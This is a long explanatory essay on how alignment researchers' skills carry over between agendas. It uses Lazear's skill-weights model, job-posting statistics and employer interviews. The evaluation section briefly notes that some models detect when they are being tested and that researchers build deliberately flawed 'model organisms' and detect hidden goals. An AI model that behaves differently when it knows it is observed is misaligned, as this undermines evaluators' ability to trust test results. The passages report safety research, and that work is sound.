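# Which skills carry over when an alignment researcher changes agenda

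## Alignment agendas and the skills they use

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. It treats control, which means monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, as a separate subject. In practice the two overlap, and the same teams often do both.

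Alignment researchers pursue very different agendas. Some study the internals of trained neural networks to see how they compute. Others have two AI systems debate in front of a judge, or prove theorems about idealised agents without running a model. When researchers change agenda, some of their skills keep their value and others lose it. Economists have studied the same problem in ordinary jobs since the 1960s, using the term "human capital" for the skills and knowledge that make a person productive at work.

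### What makes a line of work an agenda

A research agenda is a line of alignment research with its own central question, methods and measure of progress. Interpretability researchers try to find out what computation happens inside a trained network. Their methods act on model internals, meaning the network's activations and weights. An explanation counts as progress if it correctly predicts what happens when someone alters those internals. In agent foundations, a theorem or a sound definition counts as progress, even without an experiment.

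Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, uses a looser test to distinguish about 70 agendas. It groups work that has similar methods, similar aims, or the same leaders and collaborators. The reviewers found that agendas vary widely in coherence. Anthropic's work on circuits, the interacting components inside a network, is very coherent, while "iterative alignment", the routine adjustment of models based on their outputs, has no leader and, by their estimate, more than 500 full-time workers.

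The borders between agendas are partly conventional. Arb Research split and merged many agendas for the 2025 edition of their list and expect to do so again. They list reverse engineering, sparse coding and model diffing (comparing a model before and after further training) as separate agendas, but all three belong to interpretability, and a researcher who moves between them keeps most of the same tools. Moving from any of them to agent foundations is a much bigger change. Judging the size of a move therefore requires comparing the work in the two agendas, not just their names.

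### What the work consists of

Interpretability researchers spend much of the week running small experiments on model internals. In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Neel Nanda (2025) advises newcomers to make a new plot every few minutes while exploring, and to change approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. Working out what is happening can take more than half of a project. In one of his exercises, the researcher records a model's activations on 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, subtracts one average from the other, adds the difference back in while the model writes, and has a second model rate whether the text has become happier. Researchers then form hunches and try to refute them. Nanda recommends working in sprints of one to two weeks and, by default, dropping the project at the end of each. The work requires programming, machine learning engineering,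 sceptical experiment design, writing, and specialised techniques such as linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a concept off the activations, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Industry laboratories expect more engineering than academic ones. For example, the job in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* advertisement includes making the computing cluster more reliable for big jobs and improving its throughput.

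Oversight research studies how to supervise AI systems whose work people can no longer easily check. Its best-known method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, on the premise that true claims are ultimately easier to argue for than false ones. Theorists devise the rules of a debate and use complexity theory and game theory to try to prove that honesty is a winning strategy. Others run experiments. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advertisement lists multi-agent reinforcement learning experiments on debate among its representative projects. These experiments train several models together by rewarding them for how they argue. Researchers running them spend their weeks setting the rewards, launching and repairing training runs, and reading transcripts to see whether the judge was misled. Other oversight researchers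 study different questions, such as how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The distinctive skills are reinforcement learning and the design of rules and incentives, along with proof for theoretical work.

In evaluation, researchers measure what a model can do or tends to do. In an audit, they combine these measurements with other evidence to judge a model or its developer. The *Shallow Review* website groups evaluations by what they test, such as the autonomous completion of long tasks, knowledge useful for weapons, or a model's awareness of its own situation. Researchers write scripts and prompts to generate test questions, run the tests, and look closely at strange answers. They also build "model organisms", which are models with a deliberate and known flaw. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has several examples, including one for an auditing game, in which investigators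 try to discover what is wrong with a model. Casper and Mindermann point out that results can depend heavily on the tools, memory and other software around the model, so evaluators have to document the whole set-up. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which weakens any conclusion drawn from good behaviour. Researchers in this area need to judge what a test really measures, build software tools, think like an adversary, and report their work precisely.

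Agent foundations has the least to do with present-day models. Its researchers try to define ideas such as agency, optimisation and abstraction exactly, and then prove theorems about them. Arb Research describe the plan as understanding agents rigorously, finding impossibility results and the conditions that any aligned system must meet, and eventually designing systems that stay safe when they reflect on themselves. The output is proofs and essays, such as Alex Altair's "Agent foundations: not really math, not really science". Researchers spend their time stating problems precisely enough to prove something about them, looking for counterexamples and arguing over drafts. They need to be skilled in proof, mathematical logic, probability and decision theory, and to have the philosophical judgement to tell whether a formal definition has captured the idea. One well-known product is logical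 induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

All four kinds of work need research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and experiments and to drop failing ones. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that taste is perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. Taste may not carry over fully. Nanda warns researchers who come to interpretability from other fields that they will have to relearn at least some of their instincts.

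Researchers also sometimes use techniques from one agenda in another. One project on Anthropic's blog uses an interpretability method for auditing: researchers train language models to answer questions about their own activations, then test whether the answers expose misalignment introduced during later training. The mix of skills within each agenda is also changing, because teams increasingly have AI agents write whole software features.

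### General and firm-specific human capital

Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, distinguished general from specific on-the-job training. General training makes a worker more productive in many firms besides the one that provides it. For example, a doctor who trains at one hospital can use the skills at others. Specific training raises productivity more in the firm that provides it than elsewhere, and completely specific training has no use elsewhere. Becker's example is what new employees learn about their own organisation. Much real training is partly general and partly specific, and he treated it as the sum of the two components.

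The distinction determines who loses when a job ends. Other employers will pay for the doctor's skills, so training raises the doctor's market wage, which stays higher after a move to another hospital. No other employer will pay for completely specific skills. Workers who helped pay for such training by accepting lower starting wages lose their investment if the firm lays them off, and the firm loses its share if they quit.

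For an alignment researcher, fluency in a common programming library is general human capital, while knowing which of a company's internal tools still work is firm-specific. The firm-specific skill seems minor by comparison. Lazear (2003) raised this objection to the whole theory in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, remarking that teachers of the subject fall back on examples such as knowing where the restrooms are. He proposed instead that all skills are general but firms use them in different proportions. This idea fits agendas better than Becker's division of skills into general and firm-specific.

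### Why an agenda is neither a firm nor an occupation

Alignment agendas don't correspond to employers, so Becker's division of skills by firm is the wrong one for alignment research. One employer may run several agendas. Anthropic lists seven topics for its Alignment Science team, from scalable oversight to model welfare, and has a separate team that aims to reverse-engineer how trained models work, according to its *Research Scientist, Interpretability* advertisement. Google DeepMind has teams for interpretability, oversight and loss of control. Several employers may also share one agenda. Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute both work on debate, and Arb Research lists the funders of sparse coding as "everyone, roughly".

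Researchers can change agenda without changing employer. They keep their firm-specific human capital, including their knowledge of the codebase and their colleagues' trust, but their best techniques may be of no use on the new agenda. Researchers who take the same agenda to a new employer must learn a new organisation, but they keep their knowledge of the problem and its methods. A record of job changes alone does not distinguish a change of agenda from a change of employer.

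Job titles are no better a guide to which skills carry over. Anthropic's advertisement for a research engineer or scientist covers all seven topics with one list of requirements: significant engineering experience, some empirical AI research, and some familiarity with technical safety work. Within a single agenda, people do quite different jobs. Anthropic expects its interpretability researchers to design experiments, both in toy settings and in large models, and to analyse the features and circuits they find, while its interpretability engineers maintain shared infrastructure. These engineers may well find it easier than the researchers do to move to oversight, because maintaining a cluster involves much the same work whatever runs on it.

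MATS Research found another divide at the leading AI companies, between research and production. Production staff build safety methods into products without making the model worse at following instructions or writing code. That takes years of industry experience, and the companies fill these jobs mostly with their own engineers. A researcher there might find it easier to change agenda than to move into production.

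### When the evidence counts against an agenda

The work researchers could do elsewhere affects how readily they give up on an agenda that is not working. Nanda wrote in 2025 that interpretability's fad for incremental papers on SAEs, some of them his own, was nearly over. He also wrote that the goal of completely reverse-engineering a model now seemed to him "basically doomed". Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on SAEs and made SAE research a lower priority. Yet Arb Research listed 44 outputs on sparse coding for the year to November 2025, and estimated that 50 to 100 people worked on it full-time.

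Some of those people will have had good reasons to carry on. Nanda himself still recommends SAEs for exploring phenomena that nobody yet understands, and allows that he may be wrong about the rest. But people's reasons for staying can also depend on what they would lose by leaving. A researcher whose main skill is agenda-bound, with high value in one agenda and little or none in the others, would produce much less after leaving, and so has a motive to read bad news generously. A colleague whose skills are mostly portable, in that many agendas use them, can act on the same news with little loss of output. This is an argument from incentives, not an observed pattern. The same incentives may also lead people who cannot easily leave to see an unfashionable idea through to a result that others would have missed.

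Researchers can also leave an agenda only in part. The *Shallow Review* entry on *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) covers researchers who have set aside full reverse engineering and apply probes and similar light tools to concrete problems, such as detecting hidden goals. They have changed their question and their measure of progress but kept many of their methods, so the switch is about as easy as a change of agenda can be.

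The hiring market makes bigger changes of agenda harder. According to MATS Research, safety organisations are so short of senior people to supervise others that they hire mainly those who can contribute right away. They may see an experienced researcher who needs months to learn a new agenda as much like a junior one. In late 2025, demand was strongest for people who can quickly run experiments on established agendas, which favours newcomers whose experimental skills already fit.

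The first step in assessing a particular move is to calculate how much output the researcher would lose, given how much each skill adds to output in the old agenda and in the new one. Lazear's model supplies the formula, but its inputs have to be measured from real agendas. These measurements are coarse because a label like "mathematics" or "machine learning" can cover skills with little in common, so the next step is to examine each important skill in technical detail. The careers of people who have moved then provide a check on the estimate.

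## How to calculate what a move costs: Lazear's skill-weights model

Edward Lazear, a labour economist at Stanford, built his model to explain why many studies had found that an extra year with the same employer raises wages by nearly as much as an extra year of work in general. Becker's theory attributes this effect of staying with an employer to firm-specific human capital, but Lazear doubted that workers had enough of it to explain the effect. He pointed out that academics learn some useful things about their own university, but far more about their subject from seminars, papers and colleagues. He thought the same was true of virtually every job.

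Economists disagree about how much ten years with one employer adds to pay. People who stay that long may have suited the job from the start, so a simple comparison of stayers and leavers exaggerates what the years themselves added. Sanders and Taber (2012), in *Life-Cycle Wage Growth and Heterogeneous Human Capital*, review three attempts to correct for this. Two put the gain at under about 10% and about 28%, and a third, which tried to reconcile them, put it at about 12%. If the lower estimates are right, there is less to explain. But studies of layoffs suggest that the losses are real. Autor (2003), in *Lecture Note*, a handout for economics students, cites one on long-serving workers at distressed firms in Pennsylvania, whose earnings settled about 25% below their old level.

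Lazear starts with a small Silicon Valley company he knew that sold tax software. Its managers needed some tax law, some economics and some Java programming. Many other employers want each skill, but few if any want all three in the same amounts. A manager who leaves might find a job that uses the tax law and the programming but hardly any economics, and would then earn nothing from the economics. In the version Lazear published in 2009, the skills are programming, economics and accounting, and perhaps only one firm wants people trained in all three.

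### Two skills and two periods

The model has two skills, A and B. Each firm gives a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to skill A and the remaining weight to skill B. A worker with amounts A and B of the two skills earns

y = λA + (1 − λ)B

At a firm with λ = 0.9, a unit of A adds nine times as much to earnings as a unit of B.

In the first period the worker trains at a firm with weight λ₁. In the second period the worker stays there with probability p, and otherwise has to move to another firm whose weight is a matter of chance. Training costs C(A, B). Before knowing whether they will stay, workers choose A and B to maximise expected earnings minus the cost of training:

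p[λ₁A + (1 − λ₁)B] + (1 − p)[mA + (1 − m)B] − C(A, B)

Here m is the average weight that other firms give to A. Only the average matters, because earnings are linear in λ.

At the best choice, one more unit of a skill costs exactly what it adds to expected earnings. This gives two equations, which economists call first-order conditions:

marginal cost of A = pλ₁ + (1 − p)m

marginal cost of B = p(1 − λ₁) + (1 − p)(1 − m)

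Workers therefore train for a blend of the present firm's mix and the market's average mix. The blend depends on p, the probability that they stay, and ranges from the market's average alone at p = 0 to the present firm's mix alone at p = 1.

Call the chosen amounts A* and B*. Workers who move take the same skills to a firm with weight λ₂. Subtracting their new earnings from their old gives the moving loss:

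moving loss = (λ₁ − λ₂)(A* − B*)

The loss depends on how much the two firms' weights differ and how unequal the worker's two skills are. If the weights are the same, or the worker is equally good at both skills, the move costs nothing.

A convenient cost function for a worked example is (A² + B²)/2. It makes the marginal cost of each skill equal to the amount already acquired, so the first-order conditions give A* and B* directly. Suppose λ₁ = 0.9, other firms' weights average 0.5, and the worker has a 90% chance of staying. Then A* = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, and B* = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. At the old firm, this worker produces 0.9 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 0.14 = 0.788. At a firm with λ₂ = 0.5, the same skills produce 0.5. The move reduces output by 0.288, or 37%.

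A worker with a 30% chance of staying at the same firm trains more broadly, with A* = 0.62 and B* = 0.38. The worker's output at that firm is 0.596 and falls to 0.5 after the same move, a loss of 16%.

Both workers produce 0.5 in the new job. The broadly trained worker loses less only because they produced less before the move, so a small moving loss doesn't by itself mean that someone will do well in the new job. Broad training does cost less, 0.264 instead of 0.380, and it protects against a move to a very different firm. At a firm with λ₂ = 0.1, the specialist would produce 0.212 and the broadly trained worker 0.404.

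### How large the average loss can be

If other firms' weights average 0.5, the quadratic cost function gives A* − B* = p(2λ₁ − 1). Averaging the moving loss over all possible pairs of firms then gives 2p times the variance of the weights. If weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12 and the expected loss is p/6. If each firm uses only one of the two skills, so that λ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the variance is 1/4 and the expected loss is p/2. These two formulas match the results of Lazear's simulation to within 0.005:

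| Chance of staying (p) | Even spread: p/6 | Even spread: simulation | Weights of 0 or 1: p/2 | Weights of 0 or 1: simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.15 | 0.148 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.30 | 0.299 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.45 | 0.445 |

In all of these simulations, the workers who move still earn about 0.5 on average, which is the return to their general experience. In the most extreme case, the loss from leaving is about 90% as large as that return. Lazear wanted to show that a loss that large could occur even if no skill was tied to one firm. But he needed to make the extreme assumptions that each firm uses a single skill and that workers are nearly certain to keep their jobs. With evenly spread weights, the loss in his results is at most 30% of the return to experience. The simulations show that differences in skill weights can explain large losses, but not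 how much of the real losses they explain.

### Unusual jobs, thin markets and the cost of training

Lazear predicted that people who leave firms with unusual skill mixes lose more. In the quadratic example, the loss on moving to an average firm is 2p(λ₁ − 0.5)². With p = 0.9, a worker leaving a firm with λ₁ = 0.7 loses 0.072, while one leaving a firm with λ₁ = 0.9 loses 0.288. The second loss is four times as large because the firm is twice as far from the average and its workers' training is twice as lopsided. Lazear expected the largest losses in new industries that combine skills in uncommon ways. Alignment research plausibly fits that description, since oversight theorists, for instance, combine complexity theory with game theory and the study of language models.

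Lazear also showed that workers tend to specialise further the longer they stay, because those who have kept their job for one period continue training and choose training more suited to their present firm. A researcher who has spent eight years on one agenda may therefore have more to lose by switching than a colleague who has spent two, partly because of what they chose to learn in the later years.

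The loss also depends on market thickness, the number of openings with skill weights close to those of the present job. Lazear modelled a thicker market by giving departing workers two offers instead of one and letting them take the one that suits their skills better. If the weights on offer are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the better of two offers for the earlier worker with λ₁ = 0.9 and p = 0.9 has an average λ of 2/3, compared with 1/2 for a single offer. The expected loss falls from 0.288 to 0.176, even though the worker specialises slightly more, knowing that the market is thicker. Becker's theory has no obvious counterpart to this effect, because firm-specific knowledge, such as where the restrooms are, doesn't become more useful when there are more firms to move to.

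Market thickness also affects who pays for training. In Becker's account, workers pay for general training because they can take it to any employer. Lazear argued that workers at the tax-software company would not pay the full cost of learning tax law, economics and Java, since no other firm would reward the combination. The company has to pay part of it, even though each subject is useful elsewhere. Autor agreed that this holds as long as the expected loss from moving is positive. Lazear's reasoning may help explain why firms in German-speaking countries spend heavily on apprenticeships in apparently general skills. *Specificity of occupational training and occupational mobility* (Geel, Mure and Backes-Gellner, 2011) studied that question by building skill weights for occupations. The reasoning would also mean that an alignment team with an unusual mix of skills should expect to train its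 recruits at its own expense, even in ordinary programming or mathematics.

Sanders and Taber add two reasons why people may not get the training that is best for them or for the economy. Workers learn too little of a skill if a future employer will capture part of its benefit. A firm that fears losing its staff to a slightly better employer may train them too much in the skills it values most and too little in those that other employers would also use. A research lead who wants to keep a good team has the same motive, though nobody has measured how often leads act on it.

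Some of Lazear's other predictions are less secure. He expected workers who leave large firms to lose more, because large firms have lower turnover and their staff may specialise more. He also expected workers who join large firms to lose less, because large firms offer more kinds of job. Autor complained that Lazear had stated several of these implications "very loosely" and asked his students whether they followed. The predictions about firm size depend on facts about turnover and job variety that are not part of the model. It would be rash to assume that a researcher loses more by leaving a large agenda than by leaving a small one.

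### When a move brings a gain

The moving loss can be negative, as in Lazear's example of workers who expect to leave soon. Suppose a firm gives skill A a weight of 0.4, the average elsewhere is 0.7, and a worker has only a 10% chance of staying. The worker trains mainly for other firms, with A* = 0.67 and B* = 0.33, and produces 0.466 at the first firm. After a move to an average firm, output rises to 0.568. Someone who spends a three-month fellowship on a niche agenda while preparing for a job in a bigger agenda is in much the same position.

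A worker can also gain by moving to a firm that gives even more weight to their stronger skill. The specialist in the first example, with A* = 0.86, produces 0.788 at the old firm but would produce 0.86 at a firm that used only skill A. Lazear's statement that workers who are certain to stay can do no better elsewhere is therefore true on average, if other firms' weights average 0.5, but not of every move. Once a worker's skills are fixed, the best match is the firm that gives the most weight to their stronger skill.

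Alignment researchers who are much better at one skill than at the rest of their job should look at agendas where that skill matters more, even if the subject is unfamiliar. An interpretability researcher who is an excellent engineer but a mediocre experimenter might be more productive running training infrastructure for an oversight team.

### Skills that only one agenda uses

Becker's firm-specific skill is a special case of the model in which each firm has a skill of its own, with a positive weight at that firm and zero weight everywhere else. Sanders and Taber include it in their version the same way, and Autor describes it as the thinnest possible market, one with a single buyer. Lazear considered the case unrealistic. To explain returns to tenure as large as the returns to experience, such skills would have to contribute as much as all of a worker's other skills combined.

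An agenda-bound skill is specific in Becker's sense, with an agenda in place of a firm, if its weight in other agendas is exactly zero. If that weight is small but positive, the skill is general but badly matched to the new work. The specialist with A* = 0.86 and B* = 0.14 loses 37% of output when the weight on A falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and 82% when it falls to zero.

Lazear's reason for dismissing the special case is also weaker for agendas than for firms. A researcher can easily spend years on one technique, which may then account for much of that person's human capital. But several teams may work on the same agenda, so a skill tied to it is often useful to more than one employer, and the researcher is in trouble only if the whole agenda shrinks.

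Whether a skill's weight is really zero depends partly on how narrowly one describes the skill. "Training sparse autoencoders" may have no use in a team that never looks at model internals, but "training networks on very large datasets and diagnosing why they fail" describes much of the same competence and has many uses. Most specialised skills probably have both agenda-specific and portable parts, so it is better to estimate the new agenda's weight for each part separately.

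### From two skills to many

With more than two skills, a person's output in an agenda is the sum of each skill multiplied by its weight there. Sanders and Taber write wages in this form, with a vector of skills and a vector of the prices that a job pays for them. They call Lazear's 2009 article the closest to their own model. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the researcher's skill levels, and v and w are the skill weights in the old and new agendas, then

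moving loss = (v₁ − w₁)s₁ + (v₂ − w₂)s₂ + … + (vₙ − wₙ)sₙ

Dividing this by output in the old agenda gives the loss as a share. All skills need a common scale, such as 0 for no competence and 10 for the best people in the field, because the size of a weight depends on the units of the skill. The weights in each agenda should also add up to 1, as they do in Lazear's version, so that the loss reflects only the mix of skills.

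For example, suppose that an experimental agenda gives weights of 0.7 to engineering, 0.1 to proof and 0.2 to writing, and a theoretical agenda gives 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. These numbers are invented. The same move then has very different effects on different people:

| Researcher | Engineering, proof, writing | Output in experimental agenda | Output in theoretical agenda | Loss on moving to theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
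| Engineer | 8, 2, 5 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 44% |
| Engineer who is good at proofs | 8, 7, 5 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 7% |
| All-rounder | 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0% |

The first engineer loses 4.0 from the lower weight on engineering and gets back 1.0 from the higher weight on proof. Writing has the same weight in both agendas, so it doesn't affect the loss. The all-rounder loses nothing, and would lose nothing however different the two agendas were. A move in the opposite direction can cause just as large a loss. A theorist with skills of 2, 8 and 5 would lose 48% of output on joining the experimental agenda. A large difference in skill weights is therefore a sign that a move may reduce output, but the size of the loss depends on the person's skills.

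When the model is applied to agendas, p is the chance that a researcher will still be working on the present agenda in a few years. Researchers influence that chance, and Sanders and Taber show that this can make two different plans sensible. In one of their simulations, a worker has an 80% chance of an outside offer and can spend time on a skill that only the present firm values. The worker can do well by spending very little time on the skill and taking the outside job if it comes, or by investing heavily and turning the offer down. Plans in between are worse than either. Early-career researchers may face a similar choice, and could do badly by half-learning a specialised technique and then leaving.

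The formula compares productivity, not the value of the work. A theorem and an explanation of a circuit have no common unit, so output in each agenda has to be measured against what a fully skilled person would achieve there. A researcher who thinks the new agenda matters more can weigh its greater value against the loss in productivity. The first engineer in the table would produce 6.8 in the current agenda and 3.8 in the new one, so moving would do more good only if a unit of work in the new agenda is worth more than about 1.8 times as much. A researcher who has concluded that their current agenda is failing may think the new one easily meets that threshold.

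### How well the assumptions fit research

In real jobs, strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another less than the formula assumes. The formula adds skills together, so enough engineering skill can compensate for being unable to prove anything. In *Multidimensional Skills, Sorting, and Human Capital Accumulation*, Lise and Postel-Vinay (2017) compared American workers' skills with their jobs' requirements. They estimated the cost of a mismatch as a share of the surplus, which is the job's value to worker and employer beyond what they would have without it. Cognitive skill one standard deviation below the requirement costs 129% of the surplus, which makes the match worse than none, while skill one standard deviation above it costs only 2%.

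Adding up skills assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. At the opposite extreme, a person's output depends entirely on their weakest skill. Lazear (2002), in *Entrepreneurship*, made that assumption about people who start companies, and concluded that founders should be competent in many skills even if they excel at none. A researcher working alone is in a similar position, whereas one in a team can have a colleague write the proofs. It therefore makes sense to check first whether the researcher meets the minimum level in each skill that the new agenda weights heavily, or will have a collaborator who does. If not, the formula will understate the loss.

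Lazear's model also gives workers no say in whether they move or where they go, while most researchers choose both. Sanders and Taber let workers compare an outside offer with their present job and take whichever pays more, so nobody accepts a loss. Researchers who do accept one presumably have another reason to move, such as doubts about their old agenda. People who have already moved are therefore a poor guide to what others would lose, since those with the most to lose tend to stay.

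The two-period model also assumes that nobody learns anything after moving, so the moving loss is an estimate for the first weeks in the new job. Lise and Postel-Vinay estimated that workers take about seven and a half years to close half of a gap in cognitive skill and less than two years for manual skill, while interpersonal skill hardly changes at all. These are broad categories, and a good programmer can learn a new library in weeks. An initial loss of 30% eventually adds up to about five months of lost output if it halves every year, but more than three years if it halves every seven and a half years. Cognitive skill beyond what a job requires takes about 17 years to fade by half, so a researcher who tries a new agenda for a year or two should be able to return to the old one, provided that its techniques haven't changed much.

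Lazear used earnings to measure what a person's skills produce, but even among ordinary workers, pay can fall for other reasons. Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023) found that in Germany the lasting fall in wages after a layoff comes mainly from moving to firms that pay less. But in Washington State, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) found that lower-paying employers accounted for only 17% of the losses, while the loss of a good match between worker and employer explained more than half of the fall in wages. That result fits Lazear's model better, although a good match can involve more than skills.

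In AI research, pay tracks output even less closely. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* roughly estimates annual pay at about $50,000 for a postdoc and more than $30 million for the most sought-after people at the leading companies. A postdoc who joined one of those companies might earn many times more for much the same work. At a non-profit, donors and grant budgets limit salaries, and the people who benefit from the research mostly don't pay for it. Someone who leaves a company for a non-profit could take a large pay cut and produce just as much. The moving loss in alignment therefore has to be estimated from what people can do in the new agenda, with salaries as a weak clue at most.

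## Measuring which skills an agenda uses and how many teams want the same mix

Lazear's formula takes the skill weights as given. Nobody seems to have published a set of weights for alignment agendas, so anyone who wants to use the formula has to estimate them. A rough estimate takes four steps:

1. List the skills that the old and new agendas use. The list should separate skills that people learn separately, such as proof and GPU programming, even if employers call both of them "research".
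2. Choose a source for the weights: job advertisements, interviews with hiring managers, or records of how people spend their working time.
3. Calculate the skill distance, a number for how far apart the two sets of weights lie.
4. Count the openings that lie a short distance from the present job, to find the market thickness.

None of these sources measures a skill weight directly. Advertisements show how often employers ask for a skill, not how much one more unit of it adds to output. Hiring managers can explain which skills they would give up to get others, but they are describing the people they would like to hire. Records of working time come closest to the work itself. *How General Is Human Capital?* (Gathmann and Schönberg, 2010) took a similar approach to ordinary jobs, using data on the tasks people perform in each occupation, and found skills more portable than earlier research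 had suggested. But time doesn't measure weight either, since a researcher may spend a week repairing a training run and ten minutes deciding to abandon the experiment, and the ten minutes may matter more. No alignment team appears to have published records of its working time, so only advertisements and interviews are available.

### What 3,654 job postings ask for

The largest collection of job advertisements comes from the job board of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The board labels each advertisement with one to three tags for the skills the job needs most. A 2026 analysis counted the tags on all 3,654 AI safety and security jobs posted by 540 organisations between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026.

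Research was the most common tag, on 43% of postings, followed by policy, software engineering, operations (19.2%) and information security. Management appeared on 14% and outreach on 6.9%. Data, legal and finance skills each appeared on less than 3%. The analyst also sorted some employers into four types, using simple rules such as whether the name included "university" or "college". The employers classed as AI companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek.

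| Tag | All postings (3,654) | AI companies (645) | Academia (229) | Public bodies (386) | Non-profits (440) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 43.0% | 37.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 46.6% |
| Policy | 24.4% | 14.0% | 22.3% | 54.9% | 29.8% |
| Software engineering | 20.7% | 39.2% | at least 10.0% | 23.6% | at least 9.8% |
| Information security | 18.7% | 48.7% | 19.7% | not given | not given |

The four types cover only 1,700 postings, fewer than half, because many small companies fitted none of them. The types still differ greatly. AI companies asked for information security more often than for research, while universities asked for research in six postings out of seven. Non-profits were the only type with outreach among their three most common tags, at 21%.

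The average for public bodies combines different rates for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, and the rest. A third of AISI's postings asked for software engineering, compared with 11.7% at the other public bodies. AISI accounted for 215 of the 386 postings.

The most common pairs of tags were research with policy (414 postings) and research with software engineering (362), but research is so common that it often appears beside other tags by chance. If tags were independent, research and software engineering would appear together on about 326 postings, so the actual count is only 11% higher. Software engineering and information security appeared together on 231 postings, 63% more than expected by chance, while research and information security appeared together on 192, about a third fewer than expected. Security engineering therefore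 looks like a distinct line of work that draws on software engineers, and the companies' demand for it doesn't imply demand for research skills.

The tags are also very coarse. "Research" covers interpretability experiments, proofs about idealised agents, and legal research, which is why 25 of the 44 postings with a legal tag also have a research tag. No tag covers research taste or clear writing. The board's staff record only the most important skills, so a job may use skills it isn't tagged with. The definitions also changed during the period, as strategy was part of operations until mid-2024.

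The count of jobs has other errors. Some organisations fill posts without advertising them, or advertise them elsewhere, and the analyst suspected that senior posts were especially likely to be missing. A posting may also cover several hires, or be one of several for the same hire. Three years is a long time in AI research, so weights for a move today are best estimated from only the most recent year of advertisements.

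### Calculating skill distance

Cosine similarity is a common way to compare two mixes of skills. It treats each mix as an arrow whose coordinates are the skill weights and measures how closely the arrows point in the same direction. With three skills, and weights a₁, a₂, a₃ in one job and b₁, b₂, b₃ in the other,

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / [√(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²)]

skill distance = 1 − similarity

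If no weight is negative, the distance runs from 0, for identical mixes, to 1, for jobs with no skill in common. Multiplying all of a job's weights by the same number doesn't change the result, so raw counts of postings work as well as percentages.

The counts below come from the job board. The counts for other public bodies are the totals for all public bodies minus AISI's. Each percentage is one tag's share of the combined count for the three tags, so the weights add up to 1, as Lazear's formula requires.

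| Employer | Research | Policy | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 239 (41%) | 90 (15%) | 253 (43%) |
| UK AI Security Institute | 117 (43%) | 84 (31%) | 71 (26%) |
| Other public bodies | 69 (32%) | 128 (59%) | 20 (9%) |

For the AI companies and AISI, the top of the fraction is 239 × 117 + 90 × 84 + 253 × 71 = 53,486. The bottom is the product of the two square roots, 359.5 × 160.6, or about 57,700. The similarity is therefore 0.93 and the skill distance 0.07. The same calculation for the companies and the other public bodies gives 33,071 divided by about 52,800, a similarity of 0.63 and a distance of 0.37. AISI's similarity to the other public bodies is 0.86, so on these three skills it hires more like an AI company than like the rest of the public sector.

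This result depends heavily on which skills are in the list. The calculation leaves out information security, the companies' most common tag, with 314 postings, because the analysis gives no figure for it at AISI. The tag was not among the three most common for public bodies, so at most 91 of their postings had it. Including it would lower AISI's similarity to the companies to 0.70 if none of those postings were AISI's, and leave it at 0.93 if all 91 were. For the other public bodies the range is 0.47 to 0.75, so in an extreme and unlikely case they would be closer to the companies than AISI is.

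Someone comparing employers as a whole should include information security postings, but for an alignment researcher who will never apply for a security job, they only add noise and are better removed.

Even over a small skill distance, the loss depends on the person. Suppose an engineer at an AI company has skills of 6 in research, 2 in policy and 8 in software engineering. With the shares in the table as skill weights, the engineer's output would fall by about 15% on moving to AISI and by 39% on moving to another public body. A colleague with 6 in research, 8 in policy and 2 in software engineering would gain 22% and 49% on the same moves, although the distances are the same for both people. Skill distance can narrow down a list of possible moves, and Lazear's formula can then estimate the change in output for a particular researcher.

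These are also distances between types of employer, not between agendas. AISI runs both evaluations and theoretical work on debate, and the board might tag a job on either one only as "research", so the distance between the two jobs would be zero however little the work had in common. To compare agendas, someone would have to collect the advertisements for each one and score them against a finer list that separates skills such as reinforcement learning, work on model internals, and proof. Where one advertisement covers several topics, as Anthropic's does, a researcher would need to ask the teams how their work differs.

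### What employers told MATS

MATS has interviewed employers twice. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (May 2024), by yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues, reports on 31 interviews from the winter and spring of that year. The interviews lasted between 30 minutes and two hours, and the interviewees, who spoke anonymously, included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. In late 2025, one interviewer conducted all 23 interviews in the second round, including a few on governance. Both reports summarise the interviewers' impressions without giving the number of people who expressed each view.

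The first report sorted researchers into three types:

- **Connectors** link theory to experiments and develop new agendas. They choose experiments on the basis of a theoretical picture of the problem, and usually take a long time to produce anything useful.
- **Iterators** run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. The report put Neel Nanda in this group.
- **Amplifiers** know enough to do research but are most valuable as managers, organisers and communicators.

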